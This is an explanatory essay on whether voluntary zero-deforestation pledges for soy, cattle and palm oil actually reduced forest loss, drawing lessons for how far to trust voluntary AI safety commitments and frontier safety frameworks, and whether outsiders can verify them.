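# What the fate of zero-deforestation pledges predicts for voluntary AI safety commitments

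## What was promised about forests, and what have AI companies promised?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and that carries no penalty of its own if broken. For about twenty years, companies and governments have used such promises to slow the clearing of tropical forest. Companies do this through zero-deforestation commitments, in which they promise not to produce or buy goods grown on recently cleared forest land. At least 477 companies had made such a commitment by 2017, according to Garrett, Levy and colleagues in *Criteria for effective zero-deforestation commitments*.

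Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made similar promises. They have told governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish what they find and, in the extreme case, hold a model back. The forest promises are much older, and several of their deadlines have already passed, so their record is an obvious place to look for clues about what will become of the AI promises. How useful that record is depends first on what each side promised.

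### How cleared forest reaches a consumer brand

Jopke and Schoneveld (2018), in *Corporate commitments to zero deforestation*, attribute about 40% of tropical deforestation between 2000 and 2011 to beef, soy, palm oil and wood. The companies shoppers know rarely produce these goods themselves. A Brazilian farmer clears a plot, grows soy and sells the beans to a local middleman or straight to a trading company such as Cargill or Bunge. The trader stores, crushes and ships them. A feed maker buys the meal to make chicken feed, and a restaurant in Europe serves the chicken. Palm oil takes a similar route through a mill, which presses the fruit, and then a refinery.

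Cattle move around more before slaughter. Armelin, Burnier and Grossi, in *10 Years of Terms of Adjustment of Conduct in Pará*, describe how cattle are often bred, reared and fattened on three different ranches. The slaughterhouse deals only with the last one. The earlier ranches are indirect suppliers, which sell to another farm or a middleman, so the company that made the pledge doesn't see them. A calf born on recently burned forest land can therefore reach the slaughterhouse from a ranch that has cleared nothing for decades.

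In soy and palm oil, a handful of firms connect a great many farmers with a great many shoppers. Six traders (Bunge, Cargill, ADM, COFCO, Louis Dreyfus and Amaggi) handled 57% of Brazil's soy exports in 2016, according to data from the supply-chain project Trase in Mongabay's *Trase.earth tracks commodities, links supply chains to deforestation risk* (2018). The Union of Concerned Scientists (2013), a US advocacy group, estimated that one Singapore company, Wilmar, processed or traded more than 45% of the world's palm oil. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* (2022) describes traders as a "pinch point" in global trade.

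Campaigners therefore focused on the large traders. Nobody can negotiate with every soy farmer in the Amazon, but five or six boards of directors are within reach, and a large trader that refuses a farmer's crop takes away much of the market for it. However, Toby Gardner of Trase warned in the same Mongabay article that these "incredibly powerful players" were unlikely to change unless governments pressed them or consumers paid extra. Pressure on traders also works better for exported goods, since European supermarkets have little say over beef sold in Brazil. Jopke and Schoneveld note that exports accounted for most of the deforestation behind soy and palm oil, while domestic demand accounted for more than 80% of the deforestation behind beef.

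### The forest pledges

The first big pledge came out of a campaign by Greenpeace, which published an investigation of Amazon soy in April 2006. McDonald's and other food retailers then joined Greenpeace in demanding action from the traders. Greenpeace's *Soya traders agree moratorium on Amazon deforestation following customer pressure* names Cargill, ADM, Bunge, Dreyfus and Amaggi as the firms under pressure. On 24 July 2006, two Brazilian trade bodies, Abiove for the vegetable-oil industry and Anec for grain exporters, issued Abiove and Anec's *Announcement [Brazil]* (2006). They pledged on behalf of their members not to trade soy, from the crop planted that October onward, if it came from Amazon land cleared after the day of the announcement. The pledge was to last two years.

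This became the Amazon Soy Moratorium. Its members renewed it every one or two years until 2016 and then made it indefinite, according to Rausch's *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*. Along the way they changed the cut-off date for clearing land. Abiove's *Soy Moratorium* describes a pledge not to trade or finance soy grown on land cleared after 22 July 2008, the baseline date in Brazil's Forest Code. The later date brought the pledge into line with the law but also exempted two years of clearing. Abiove and the participating companies left the pact in January 2026, Valor International reported.

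On 5 October 2009, four slaughter companies, Marfrig, Bertin, JBS-Friboi and Minerva, agreed in São Paulo to stop buying cattle from newly cleared Amazon land. Greenpeace (2009) credited the agreement partly to pressure from British buyers. The full terms, in Greenpeace's *Minimum Criteria for Industrial Scale Cattle Operations in the Brazilian Amazon Biome*, are stricter and more detailed than the soy pledge. The companies ruled out new clearing for cattle after 4 October 2009, with slightly earlier cut-off dates for three of them. They gave themselves six months to prove that no ranch selling to them directly had broken the rule, and two years to prove the same for indirect suppliers. A ranch that broke it could return only after repairing the damage and paying its fines. Federal prosecutors in the state of Pará reached separate agreements with slaughter companies the same year, but those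 grew out of lawsuits and so were not voluntary in the same sense.

Brands made their own promise through the Consumer Goods Forum at the UN climate summit in Cancún in late 2010. The forum is an industry body of about four hundred manufacturers and retailers, including Walmart, Unilever and Carrefour, with combined revenue above $2.8 trillion, according to Mongabay's *Consumer goods industry announces goal of zero deforestation in Cancun* (2010). Its board pledged to "mobilise resources" within members' businesses "to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020". The board did not promise to stop buying anything, so a company could spend some money, miss the target completely and still argue that it had helped.

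Palm oil traders made tighter promises, labelled "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation". Peat is waterlogged soil that releases its stored carbon when planters drain it. Wilmar International's *No Deforestation, No Peat, No Exploitation Policy* (2013), dated 5 December, applies to the company's own plantations and to every third-party supplier. It defined forest by sorting land into six classes, from dense forest down to open ground, and ruled out planting on the top four, which left young scrub and already bare land available. Wilmar was to stop its own clearing immediately, and suppliers had until 31 December 2015 to comply with the whole policy.

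Governments made pledges later, with broader goals. Endorsers of the New York Declaration on Forests of 23 September 2014 pledged to "at least halve" the loss of natural forests by 2020 and "strive to end" it by 2030. They also promised to support the private-sector goal of removing deforestation from palm oil, soy, paper and beef by 2020. By November 2015, the United Nations' *Forests Action Statements and Action Plans* (2015) listed 187 endorsers: national and regional governments, companies, indigenous organisations and campaign groups. They included three Brazilian states but not Brazil's federal government.

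It did join the Glasgow Leaders' Declaration on Forests and Land Use, in which national leaders committed at the November 2021 climate summit to "halt and reverse forest loss and land degradation by 2030". The UK government's *World leaders summit on ‘Action on forests and land use’* lists 145 endorsers as of January 2022, which together have more than 90% of the world's forests. Hoppe and Scheewel (2026), in *Glasgow Declaration on Forests and Land-use*, count 143 governments and the European Union.

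### Gross and net, company and country

"Zero deforestation" can mean several things. Under a gross target, nobody in the supply chain may clear forest. Under a net target, new planting can make up for clearing, so a company that fells 1,000 hectares of old forest and plants 1,000 hectares of young trees elsewhere has met a net target but broken a gross one. Garrett and colleagues add a third and usually weakest kind, a ban on illegal clearing only, which holds a company only to existing law. In the Brazilian cattle industry, the Pará prosecutors' agreements concern illegal clearing, whereas the voluntary pledge Greenpeace negotiated rules out any clearing, even with a permit.

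There is a reasonable argument for net targets. In theory, a company could farm poor forest on good soil and restore rich forest on bad soil, and everyone would benefit. Garrett and colleagues accept the theory but find that net commitments rarely include rigorous checks on whether the replanting delivers those ecological benefits. About half the commitments they examined had net targets. Hoppe and Scheewel cite a 2022 modelling study by Gasser and colleagues, which projects that if the Glasgow signatories keep their word and end gross loss, their forests will start absorbing more carbon than they release before 2030, compared with around 2050 if they end only net loss.

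The Glasgow leaders never settled whether they meant to end all forest loss or only net loss, and the text they signed allows either reading. After the summit, an official from Indonesia, one of the signatories, called the commitment "unfair" and explained that the country would aim for no net loss by 2030.

Company and national pledges also differ in what the signatory controls. A trader can make promises about the goods it buys, and an auditor can in principle trace those goods back to a field. But the trader cannot promise that forest will stand, because farmers who clear it may sell their crop to another buyer. A government can promise an outcome for a whole territory because it can pass laws, fine farmers and protect land. However, that promise binds no particular ministry or landowner until someone turns it into policy, which the next government may not want to do.

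### The AI pledges

The first set came from the White House, which announced eight commitments in July 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the contents. Companies promised

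- to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
- to share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to run it;
- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to develop ways of marking AI-made sound and images;
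- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- to do research on risks to society; and
- to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of these eight commitments is a promise to hold a model back. Some, most obviously the last, describe things an AI company would want to do anyway. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders had no obligations for its newest model. In the September version, the comparison was with the company's own best model. Signatories said they meant to follow the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

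The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced on 21 May 2024, added a promise of restraint. Sixteen organisations signed, including the leading US developers, Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could change their approach if they explained the changes publicly.

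Some companies had started already. In 2023 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared that September, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. At the end of 2025, before the revisions of 2026, all three contained conditions for halting both the release and the development of a model.

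### If the model can do this, then the company must do that

The frameworks are all conditional. A company names a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. A conditional promise appeals to a company that does not know how fast its models will improve, because it can commit now to expensive measures that it will need only if the danger becomes real.

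OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means help beyond what that person could have got from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have strong security controls around a model that reaches this level, and strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outside users. A higher threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI has not yet specified what safeguards would suffice at that level, and promises to halt further development until it has.

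OpenAI runs the procedure internally. Its staff test the model during development and before release. A Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards the model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind set similar thresholds in the versions METR compared. A model would cross Anthropic's threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would cross Google DeepMind's if its help to actors with low to medium resources would add expected harm "at severe scale".

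The soy moratorium has the same if-then form. If a farmer grew the beans on Amazon land cleared after July 2008, the trader does not buy them. A date and a satellite image are enough to check most of that condition, but "meaningful" and "significantly" leave much to the judgment of whoever runs the test. Soy traders also had to start turning crops away with the first harvest, while an AI company can publish its framework and not have to carry out the hardest part until years later, if ever.

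### What the two sets of promises have in common

| Pledge | Date | Signatories | Core promise | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Soy Moratorium | July 2006 | Members of Abiove and Anec | No soy from newly cleared Amazon land | Cut-off date July 2006, later July 2008 |
| Cattle agreement | October 2009 | Marfrig, Bertin, JBS-Friboi, Minerva | No cattle from newly cleared Amazon land | Proof within six months (direct suppliers) or two years (indirect) |
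| Consumer Goods Forum resolution | November 2010 | Board of a 400-company body | Help achieve zero net deforestation | By 2020 |
| Wilmar palm-oil policy | December 2013 | Wilmar, for itself and its suppliers | No planting on forest or peat | At once; suppliers by end of 2015 |
| New York Declaration | September 2014 | 187 endorsers by late 2015 | Halve natural forest loss, then strive to end it | 2020 and 2030 |
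| Glasgow Declaration | November 2021 | 143 governments and the EU | Halt and reverse forest loss | By 2030 |
| White House commitments | July 2023 to July 2024 | 16 AI companies | Testing, security, disclosure, research | Until regulation takes over |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 organisations, later 20 | Publish thresholds; hold back a model if safeguards fail | Framework due by February 2025 |
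| Frontier safety frameworks | From September 2023 | 12 companies by December 2025 | In most, stronger safeguards above a capability threshold | When a model reaches the threshold |

A signatory has to give up something of value to keep the demanding pledges in this table. A trader turns away a crop that a rival may buy, and an AI company delays a model while competitors sell theirs. Economists call this a collective-action problem because the benefit, a more stable climate or a lower chance of an engineered epidemic, goes to everyone, including rivals that gave up nothing.

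A hypothetical example shows why voluntary restraint is hard. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms. Each firm's restraint costs it 3 and produces benefits worth 10, split evenly so that every firm gets 1. If all ten hold back, each receives 10, pays 3 and ends up 7 better off. If none does, each gets nothing. Yet any firm that drops out saves 3 and loses only 1, so it gains 2 whatever the other nine do. In reality the incentive to drop out is even stronger, because most of the benefit from standing forests or safe AI goes to people outside the industry.

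Companies sign pledges partly because signing itself benefits them. Garrett and colleagues list protecting market share and reputation among companies' motives, and point out that a company may gain these benefits even if it never meets the goal. Wang and colleagues raise the same worry about AI, where a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while nothing changes inside the company. Since companies benefit from signing before they bear the burden of complying, the number that sign is a poor guide to how many will keep their pledges.

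The texts also set no penalties for signatories that breach them. The United Nations called the New York Declaration "non-legally binding", and the White House commitments had no penalty or monitoring mechanism. The sanctions in the forest pledges apply to the signatories' suppliers. The cattle agreement excludes offending ranchers, and Wilmar's policy puts offending suppliers on a banned list, but neither document has a clause covering a breach by the slaughter companies or Wilmar itself. Pressure on the signatories came from buyers and prosecutors. In 2009 Princes, Clarks, Adidas and Nike said they would cancel contracts with suppliers that could not guarantee products free of Amazon destruction. Amigos da Terra's *Monitoring The Beef TAC* (2024) recounts that three slaughter companies in Pará reached agreements with prosecutors only after the prosecutors had sued.

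## Did the forest pledges reduce deforestation?

Yearly deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, from 27,800 km² to 4,500 km², according to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020). Clearing was already falling when the soy traders made their pledge in 2006, three years before the slaughter companies made theirs. Brazil's government was also raising penalties and protecting more land in those years, and crop prices dropped towards the end of the decade, so the effect of the pledges is hard to separate from these other causes. The same problem arises in Indonesia, where palm oil companies published their first pledges in 2011 and 2012, just as clearing on plantations peaked and the government began to restrict new plantations.

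Researchers have found that the Amazon Soy Moratorium saved forest, with estimates ranging from 2,300 to 18,000 km². They also found that the Indonesian pledges made no detectable difference to deforestation between 2018 and 2020.

### Keeping a pledge and changing the outcome

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the company carried out its pledge by checking suppliers and dropping those that broke the rule, whether its suppliers cleared less forest, and whether they cleared less because of the pledge. In *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance*, Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) use "compliance" to mean that suppliers avoid clearing forest, whatever their reasons. Additionality is the part of an improvement that would not have happened without the pledge.

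In the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the Amazon, seven large companies with about two-thirds of the soy market had adopted zero-deforestation commitments but had not applied them along their full supply chains, according to Mongabay's *To be effective, zero-deforestation pledges need a critical mass, study shows* (2022).

The Soy Moratorium did much better. Heilmayr and colleagues report that the moratorium's monitoring group had found only 64,316 hectares of soy that broke the rule, or 1.4% of the soy grown in the Amazon. The geographer Holly Gibbs said in Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015) that 30% of new soy fields replaced forest before the moratorium and only about 1% did afterwards.

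Those figures show high compliance, but not how much deforestation the pledge prevented. The area under soy more than doubled after 2006 as farmers planted on land that was already cleared. Some of them would have used old pasture anyway, particularly once the government began punishing illegal clearing, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how many.

### Comparing plantations with and without a pledge

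To measure additionality, a researcher has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the pledge. One common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in clearing among producers under a pledge with the change over the same years among producers outside it. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the pledge. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a fall in prices, cancels out.

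Stigler and colleagues applied this method to palm oil in Indonesia. They mapped 2,644 concessions, which are areas allocated to companies for planting, as well as 1,222 mills and the 190 company groups that own them. They used public scorecards to identify the companies that had committed all their suppliers to zero deforestation. Then they linked plantations to mills and mills to owners, and used satellite data to measure how much forest each plantation lost to industrial palm planting. These links covered only 56% of the concessions, and the researchers also excluded plantations that had no forest in 2000, so their main comparison covers 328 plantations with a pledge and 164 without.

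| Share of remaining forest cleared per year | 2001–2012 | 2018–2020 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantations with a pledge | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.63 |
| Plantations without a pledge | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.50 |
| Difference | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.12 |

(The figures are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.)

The rate of clearing fell by 93% on plantations with a pledge and by 91% on those without one. The difference between the two declines, 0.12 percentage points a year, is too small to distinguish from chance. *Declines in deforestation aren't driven by corporate sustainability pledges* (Tasoff, 2026), the University of California's announcement of the study, gives the declines as 6.63% and 6.50%, which makes them sound small. Those figures are percentage points, and clearing almost stopped in both groups.

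The method assumes that without the pledges, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can test this directly, so researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends before the pledges. These two did, which makes the comparison fairly credible.

The estimate is not very precise, though. Its standard error is 0.67 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.2. At the favourable end, pledges would have cut clearing from 1.9% a year to about 0.5%, a worthwhile reduction. The claim of no additionality therefore relies on the paper's other tests. Stigler and colleagues reran the analysis a dozen ways, including island by island, with other definitions of deforestation, and counting the years from 2013 as part of the pledge period. With a few exceptions, they found no effect.

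They also classed each plantation by the refiners that buy its oil rather than by the owner of its mill. This matters because most pledges are supposed to work through buying. But this method left only 27 plantations without a pledge, and their deforestation had not followed the same trend as the others' before 2012. Buyers also change too often for a clean comparison, since a link between a refiner and a mill has only a 47% chance of lasting from one year to the next.

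That turnover raises a more serious objection, which is that the pledges may also have protected forest on the plantations in the bottom half of the comparison. By 2020, companies with pledges controlled about 83% of palm oil refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, so a grower who sells to an uncommitted buyer this year may leave forest standing in case they want to sell to a committed one next year. If many growers did this, the method would wrongly count the forest they left standing as forest that would have survived without the pledges. Stigler and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. When they used other comparison groups that the pledges were less likely to influence, the results either confirmed the original finding or were inconclusive.

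Smallholders, who farm outside the big concessions, seem to fit the same pattern. *Limited reach of zero-deforestation commitments to Indonesian oil palm smallholders* (Chandra, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,541 farm households and interviews with 53 people along the supply chain. Clearing was low in villages that supplied companies that had made pledges, but about as low elsewhere.

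### Why Indonesian growers stopped clearing

The simplest explanation is that plantations with a pledge had little forest left to clear, which made the pledge easy to keep. On average, they lost half of their remaining forest between 2001 and 2012, and by 2012 forest covered only 11% of their land. Plantations without a pledge lost 54%, and forest covered 10% of their land. Stigler and colleagues cite an earlier study, which found that sustainability certificates for Indonesian palm oil also went mostly to plantations with little forest.

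Low palm oil prices also helped reduce clearing. Crude palm oil was much cheaper in 2018–2020 than in 2001–2012, and several studies find that growers clear more when the price rises. But prices recovered in 2021 and clearing did not increase the following year. That may only reflect the time it takes to start a plantation, though it also suggests that low prices were not the only reason clearing had fallen.

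The effect of government policy is harder to determine. In 2011 Indonesia stopped granting new concessions in primary forest and on peatland. It banned the clearing of deep peat in 2016 and froze permits for new palm plantations from 2018 to 2021. In the University of California's announcement, Stigler describes the pledges as having no effect "beyond the public policies already implemented", which suggests that those policies reduced deforestation. The paper's wording is more cautious. Campaigners and journalists complained of loopholes and weak enforcement, and some researchers doubt that the 2011 measure saved much forest. The freezes on new plantations also could not directly explain a decline in deforestation on existing plantations, the only ones in the study. The lack of forest and the low prices seem to explain that decline better.

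### A stricter test for soy

The Soy Moratorium's effect is easier to measure because it applied to one crop on one side of an ecological boundary. Heilmayr and colleagues used both limits to make comparisons. The moratorium covered the Amazon biome, the natural region of rainforest, whereas many of Brazil's anti-deforestation policies covered the Legal Amazon, an administrative area that also includes part of the Cerrado. Forest in that part of the Cerrado was therefore under many of the same public policies but outside the moratorium. Within the rainforest, the moratorium should have had little effect on land where soy does not grow well.

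The researchers laid a grid of points two kilometres apart over the region and used satellite data to see whether and when each one was cleared between 2002 and 2016. Their main analysis uses 279,360 points. After 2006, yearly clearing on land suited to soy fell by 0.70 percentage points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado, compared with 0.13 points more on unsuitable land, a difference of about 0.57 points. The full model, which also accounts for other economic and physical differences, puts the effect of the moratorium at 0.66 points, plus or minus 0.32.

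The extra comparison with unsuitable land, which makes this a "triple-differences" design, proved important. Clearing in the Amazon fell by 0.98 points more on soy land than on other land, and if the researchers had looked only there, they might have credited the traders with the whole difference. But soy land also did better than other land in the Cerrado, by 0.42 points, and the pledge can't explain that because the Cerrado had no moratorium. Heilmayr and colleagues suggest that tougher enforcement may have affected wealthy soy farmers more than cattle ranchers.

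Between 2006 and 2016, people cleared about 1.1% of the Amazon's soy-suitable forest each year. Without the moratorium, which lowered the annual rate by an estimated 0.66 percentage points, the rate would have been nearly 1.8%. Over the decade, the moratorium reduced clearing on this land by about 35% and saved 18,000 km² of forest, give or take 9,000. Even the lower estimate is a lot of forest for a pledge with no legal force.

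### Why the soy estimates are so far apart

Gollnow, Cammelli and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect in *Gaps in adoption and implementation limit the current and potential effectiveness*. The pledges reduced clearing in the Brazilian Amazon by just 1.6%, or 2,300 km², according to the University of Cambridge, where one of the researchers works. The researchers used Trase records to trace traders' soy back to the municipalities that grew it, then compared places where most of the buyers had pledged with places where most had not. Signatories cut direct deforestation for soy by 57% between 2006 and 2015 in places where they controlled the market.

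The 57% and the 1.6% are compatible because they are shares of different things. *Zero deforestation in the Amazon is now possible* (Garrett 2022) explains that the 1.6% is a share of all deforestation in the Amazon, whatever the cause. If 2,300 km² is 1.6% of the total, the total was about 144,000 km². If the same 2,300 km² is 57% of what farmers would otherwise have cleared for soy in the places the pledges reached, they would have cleared only about 4,000 km², or less than 3% of the total. Even perfect compliance could not have saved much more than that, because most people who clear the Amazon do it for other reasons, above all cattle.

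That still leaves a gap of nearly eight to one between the two estimates of forest saved.

| | Heilmayr and colleagues | Gollnow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2006–2016 | 2006–2015 |
| Land under the pledge | Soy-suitable forest in the Amazon biome | Amazon municipalities where most soy buyers had pledged |
| Compared with | The Cerrado, and land unsuited to soy | Municipalities where most buyers had not pledged |
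| Clearing counted | For any purpose | Forest turned into soy fields |
| Reduction | 35% | 57% |
| Forest saved | 18,000 km² (±9,000) | 2,300 km² |

Much of the gap probably arises because the studies count different kinds of clearing. Someone who burns forest for pasture may be hoping to sell the land to a soy farmer a few years later. Under the moratorium, soy from that land could never be sold to the main traders, so the land was worth less and there was less reason to clear it. Heilmayr and colleagues' method counts forest saved in this way, unlike Gollnow and colleagues' method. The mechanism is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is thin. Heilmayr and colleagues found that clearing for purposes other than soy fell slightly more in the Amazon than in the more distant Cerrado, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

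The comparison groups may also bias the estimates in opposite directions. Gollnow and colleagues' figure is too low if farmers in municipalities with few committed buyers still worried about losing future customers, as they may have. Heilmayr and colleagues' figure is too high if the moratorium pushed some clearing into the Cerrado. They looked for such a shift along the boundary and found it in the state of Mato Grosso but not overall. *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) estimates that clearing displaced within Brazil offsets 43–50% of the forest saved by soy pledges.

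The smaller figure better measures whether soy farmers stopped turning forest into fields, and the larger one better measures whether the moratorium protected the forest where soy could grow. Even 18,000 km² would be only about an eighth of the clearing, measured against the same rough total, so neither figure supports the idea that soy traders rescued the Amazon. A less effective pledge can prevent more deforestation if it addresses a bigger cause. Garrett writes that the cattle companies' commitments were less effective than the soy traders' but avoided about 3% of all Brazilian deforestation, compared with less than 1% for soy.

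*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) projects that the end of the pact, which most traders have now left, will lead to 14,000 km² of extra clearing over ten years, give or take 6,700. The paper received funding from the conservation group WWF-Switzerland. Its projection builds on the 2020 estimate and shares that estimate's assumptions, so it should not count as independent support for it.

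### What Brazil's government contributed

The yearly rate of clearing on Amazon land suitable for soy fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2002 and 2016. Heilmayr and colleagues attribute a quarter of that drop to the moratorium. Government policy probably explains much of the rest. In 2004 the government launched a federal action plan against deforestation, and over the following years it expanded nature reserves and indigenous lands, monitored the forest more closely by satellite, blacklisted the municipalities with the most clearing and restricted farm loans to landowners who broke forest rules. Heilmayr and colleagues estimate that clearing across the Legal Amazon fell by a further 0.46 points a year after the plan began, although the margin of error is almost as large as the estimate. They also cite earlier research by Assunção and colleagues, who found that public policies cut Amazon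 deforestation by 54% and that falling crop prices also contributed.

The government also helped the moratorium work. Traders could identify offending farms only by combining the government's satellite maps of deforestation with a public registry of rural properties. The pledge had no measurable effect on farms that were neither in the registry nor in an area that the moratorium's working group monitored. Registration or monitoring alone was associated with a reduction in deforestation of about 1.1 points a year, and the two together with a reduction of 1.5 points. Registration had no measurable effect outside the moratorium. Farmers seem to have changed their behaviour only when a buyer threatened to refuse their crop and someone could tell whose crop it was.

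This makes it hard to say how much of the 18,000 km² a voluntary pledge would have saved in a country without Brazil's satellites and land records, and it might have been very little. The moratorium also could not keep total deforestation down once other conditions changed. Clearing in the Amazon doubled between 2012 and 2019, while the traders were still refusing to buy soy from newly cleared land.

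### Do pledges matter more when pressure rises?

Stigler and colleagues do not think palm oil companies should drop their commitments. They studied a period when few growers had much reason to clear forest, and suggest that pledges could make a real difference if prices rose or the government relaxed its rules. Stigler said in the University of California's announcement that "it is in times of crisis" that commitments could play "a truly additional protective role".

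The contrast with soy gives this some support, because the soy pledge had more deforestation to prevent. Between 2006 and 2016, people in the part of the Cerrado outside the Legal Amazon cleared about 2% of soy-suitable forest a year, while Indonesian growers without a pledge cleared 0.6% a year in 2018–2020. The Indonesian study is also imprecise, and an effect as large as the one Heilmayr and colleagues found for soy would fall well within its margin of error.

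However, the argument works only if companies keep their word when doing so becomes expensive, a condition that Stigler and colleagues state themselves. Rising prices would make a pledge useful, but they also give its signatories a reason to abandon it. Compliance before prices rise is therefore weak evidence that the pledge will work as insurance when they do.

### Would AI companies have done it anyway?

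The University of Geneva's *Zero-deforestation commitments* (2026) asks whether pledges "mainly formalize changes that would have happened anyway". Several of the AI companies' commitments could easily do the same. A company that has spent heavily on training a model already has a strong reason to protect the weights from theft. It also wants to find embarrassing behaviour before its customers do, so it would do some red-teaming even without a promise to the White House. Its report that it has tested and secured the model may therefore be true but reveal little about what the promise achieved.

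The Indonesian plantations are a closer parallel to the frontier safety frameworks. A company whose models are well below a capability threshold complies with the safeguards for that threshold without giving anything up, just as a grower with no forest left complies with a ban on clearing. The company's record becomes informative only when a model crosses the threshold and the safeguards would delay a release or lose a sale.

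A proper test of additionality would need a record of what companies did before they signed, and a group of similar companies that did not sign. It would also need an outcome that outsiders can measure, such as how many days independent testers had with a model before its release, or how often they got dangerous help out of it. Whether a company has a policy document would be a poor measure, because companies with a pledge will have one almost by definition.

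The effect of the AI commitments is much harder to measure than that of the forest pledges. Stigler and colleagues had 492 plantations in their main comparison, and satellite data going back more than a decade before the pledges took effect. Only sixteen companies signed the White House commitments, and they included most of the leading American developers, so the remaining companies differ from them in size, country or ambition. Developers also copy one another. If a few signatories adopted outside testing because of the pledge and everyone else followed, comparing signatories with other companies would show no difference, even though the pledge had changed the whole industry.

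Still, the timing and wording of the commitments allow some comparisons. Apple signed a year after the first seven companies, so researchers could compare it with them over that year, though it is only one company. And since the July 2023 text left out weaker models, researchers could check whether testing improved more for the covered models than for the same companies' other models, much as Heilmayr and colleagues compared land that suits soy with land that does not. With so few companies and models, the results would be suggestive at best.

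Wang and colleagues did not make such a comparison. They graded the signatories on what they had publicly disclosed about each White House commitment, and those grades are evidence of whether the companies kept their promises. Measuring what the promises changed would also require knowing how the same companies would have scored in early 2023, and how rivals that did not sign would have scored in both years.

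## Can outsiders tell whether a pledge is being kept?

Wang and colleagues graded companies on what they disclosed, so the grades are only as reliable as the disclosures. There was better evidence for the Soy Moratorium, because farmers broke its rule in open fields that satellites photograph. Meatpackers had the same satellite images but could not trace calves from one ranch to the next. Anyone with an internet connection can check some of the AI promises, but others concern computers and meetings closed to the public.

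### How the monitors caught soy farmers

The Soy Moratorium's working group included traders and campaign organisations, and Brazil's environment ministry supported it. *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group blocked properties that had cleared more than 25 hectares of forest and planted soy there.

Suppose a farmer fells 40 hectares of rainforest in 2015 and plants soy there in 2019. Brazil's space agency maps new clearings in the Amazon every year, so the patch appears on its 2015 map, well after the moratorium's cut-off date of July 2008. Analysts check satellite images from the 2019 growing season for soy, which greens and dries on a different schedule from pasture. They then match the patch to a farm using the public registry of rural properties, where landowners record their boundaries. The group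 blocks the farm, and the traders that signed the moratorium stop buying from it.

Apart from the registration, none of this needs the farmer's cooperation, and none of it relies on the trader's word.

In the 2022/23 season the group blocked 2,000 properties, about 5% of the total, which together had 250,000 hectares of soy that broke the rule. That area was roughly 3% of the soy in the Amazon, compared with the 1.4% that Heilmayr and colleagues reported earlier. The monitoring could therefore detect falling compliance as well as individual violators.

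The monitoring had gaps. A farmer who cleared 20 hectares stayed under the limit. More seriously, a satellite image shows where soy grew but not who bought it. Rajão and colleagues note that blocked farmers often sell to cooperatives or smaller traders, usually at lower prices. If a cooperative mixes those beans with others and sells them on, a signatory may end up with soy it promised not to buy. Ruling that out would require checking the signatory's purchase records, so even the best-monitored forest pledge relied partly on the company's own paperwork.

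### The ranches before the last one

Slaughterhouses began to check the ranches that sold to them. *Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?* (Gibbs, Munger and colleagues, 2016) examines JBS slaughterhouses in Pará before and after the 2009 agreements. The share of their supplying ranches that had recently cleared forest fell from 36% in 2009 to 4% in 2013. Ranchers also rushed to register their property boundaries, because JBS would not buy from them otherwise.

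These numbers cover only direct suppliers, so they leave out the ranches where many of the cattle were born. Satellite images show whether those ranches cleared forest, but outsiders lack a record linking an animal in the slaughterhouse to the ranch where it was born. Brazilian state agencies issue permits for moving cattle that could provide this link, but they generally do not publish them.

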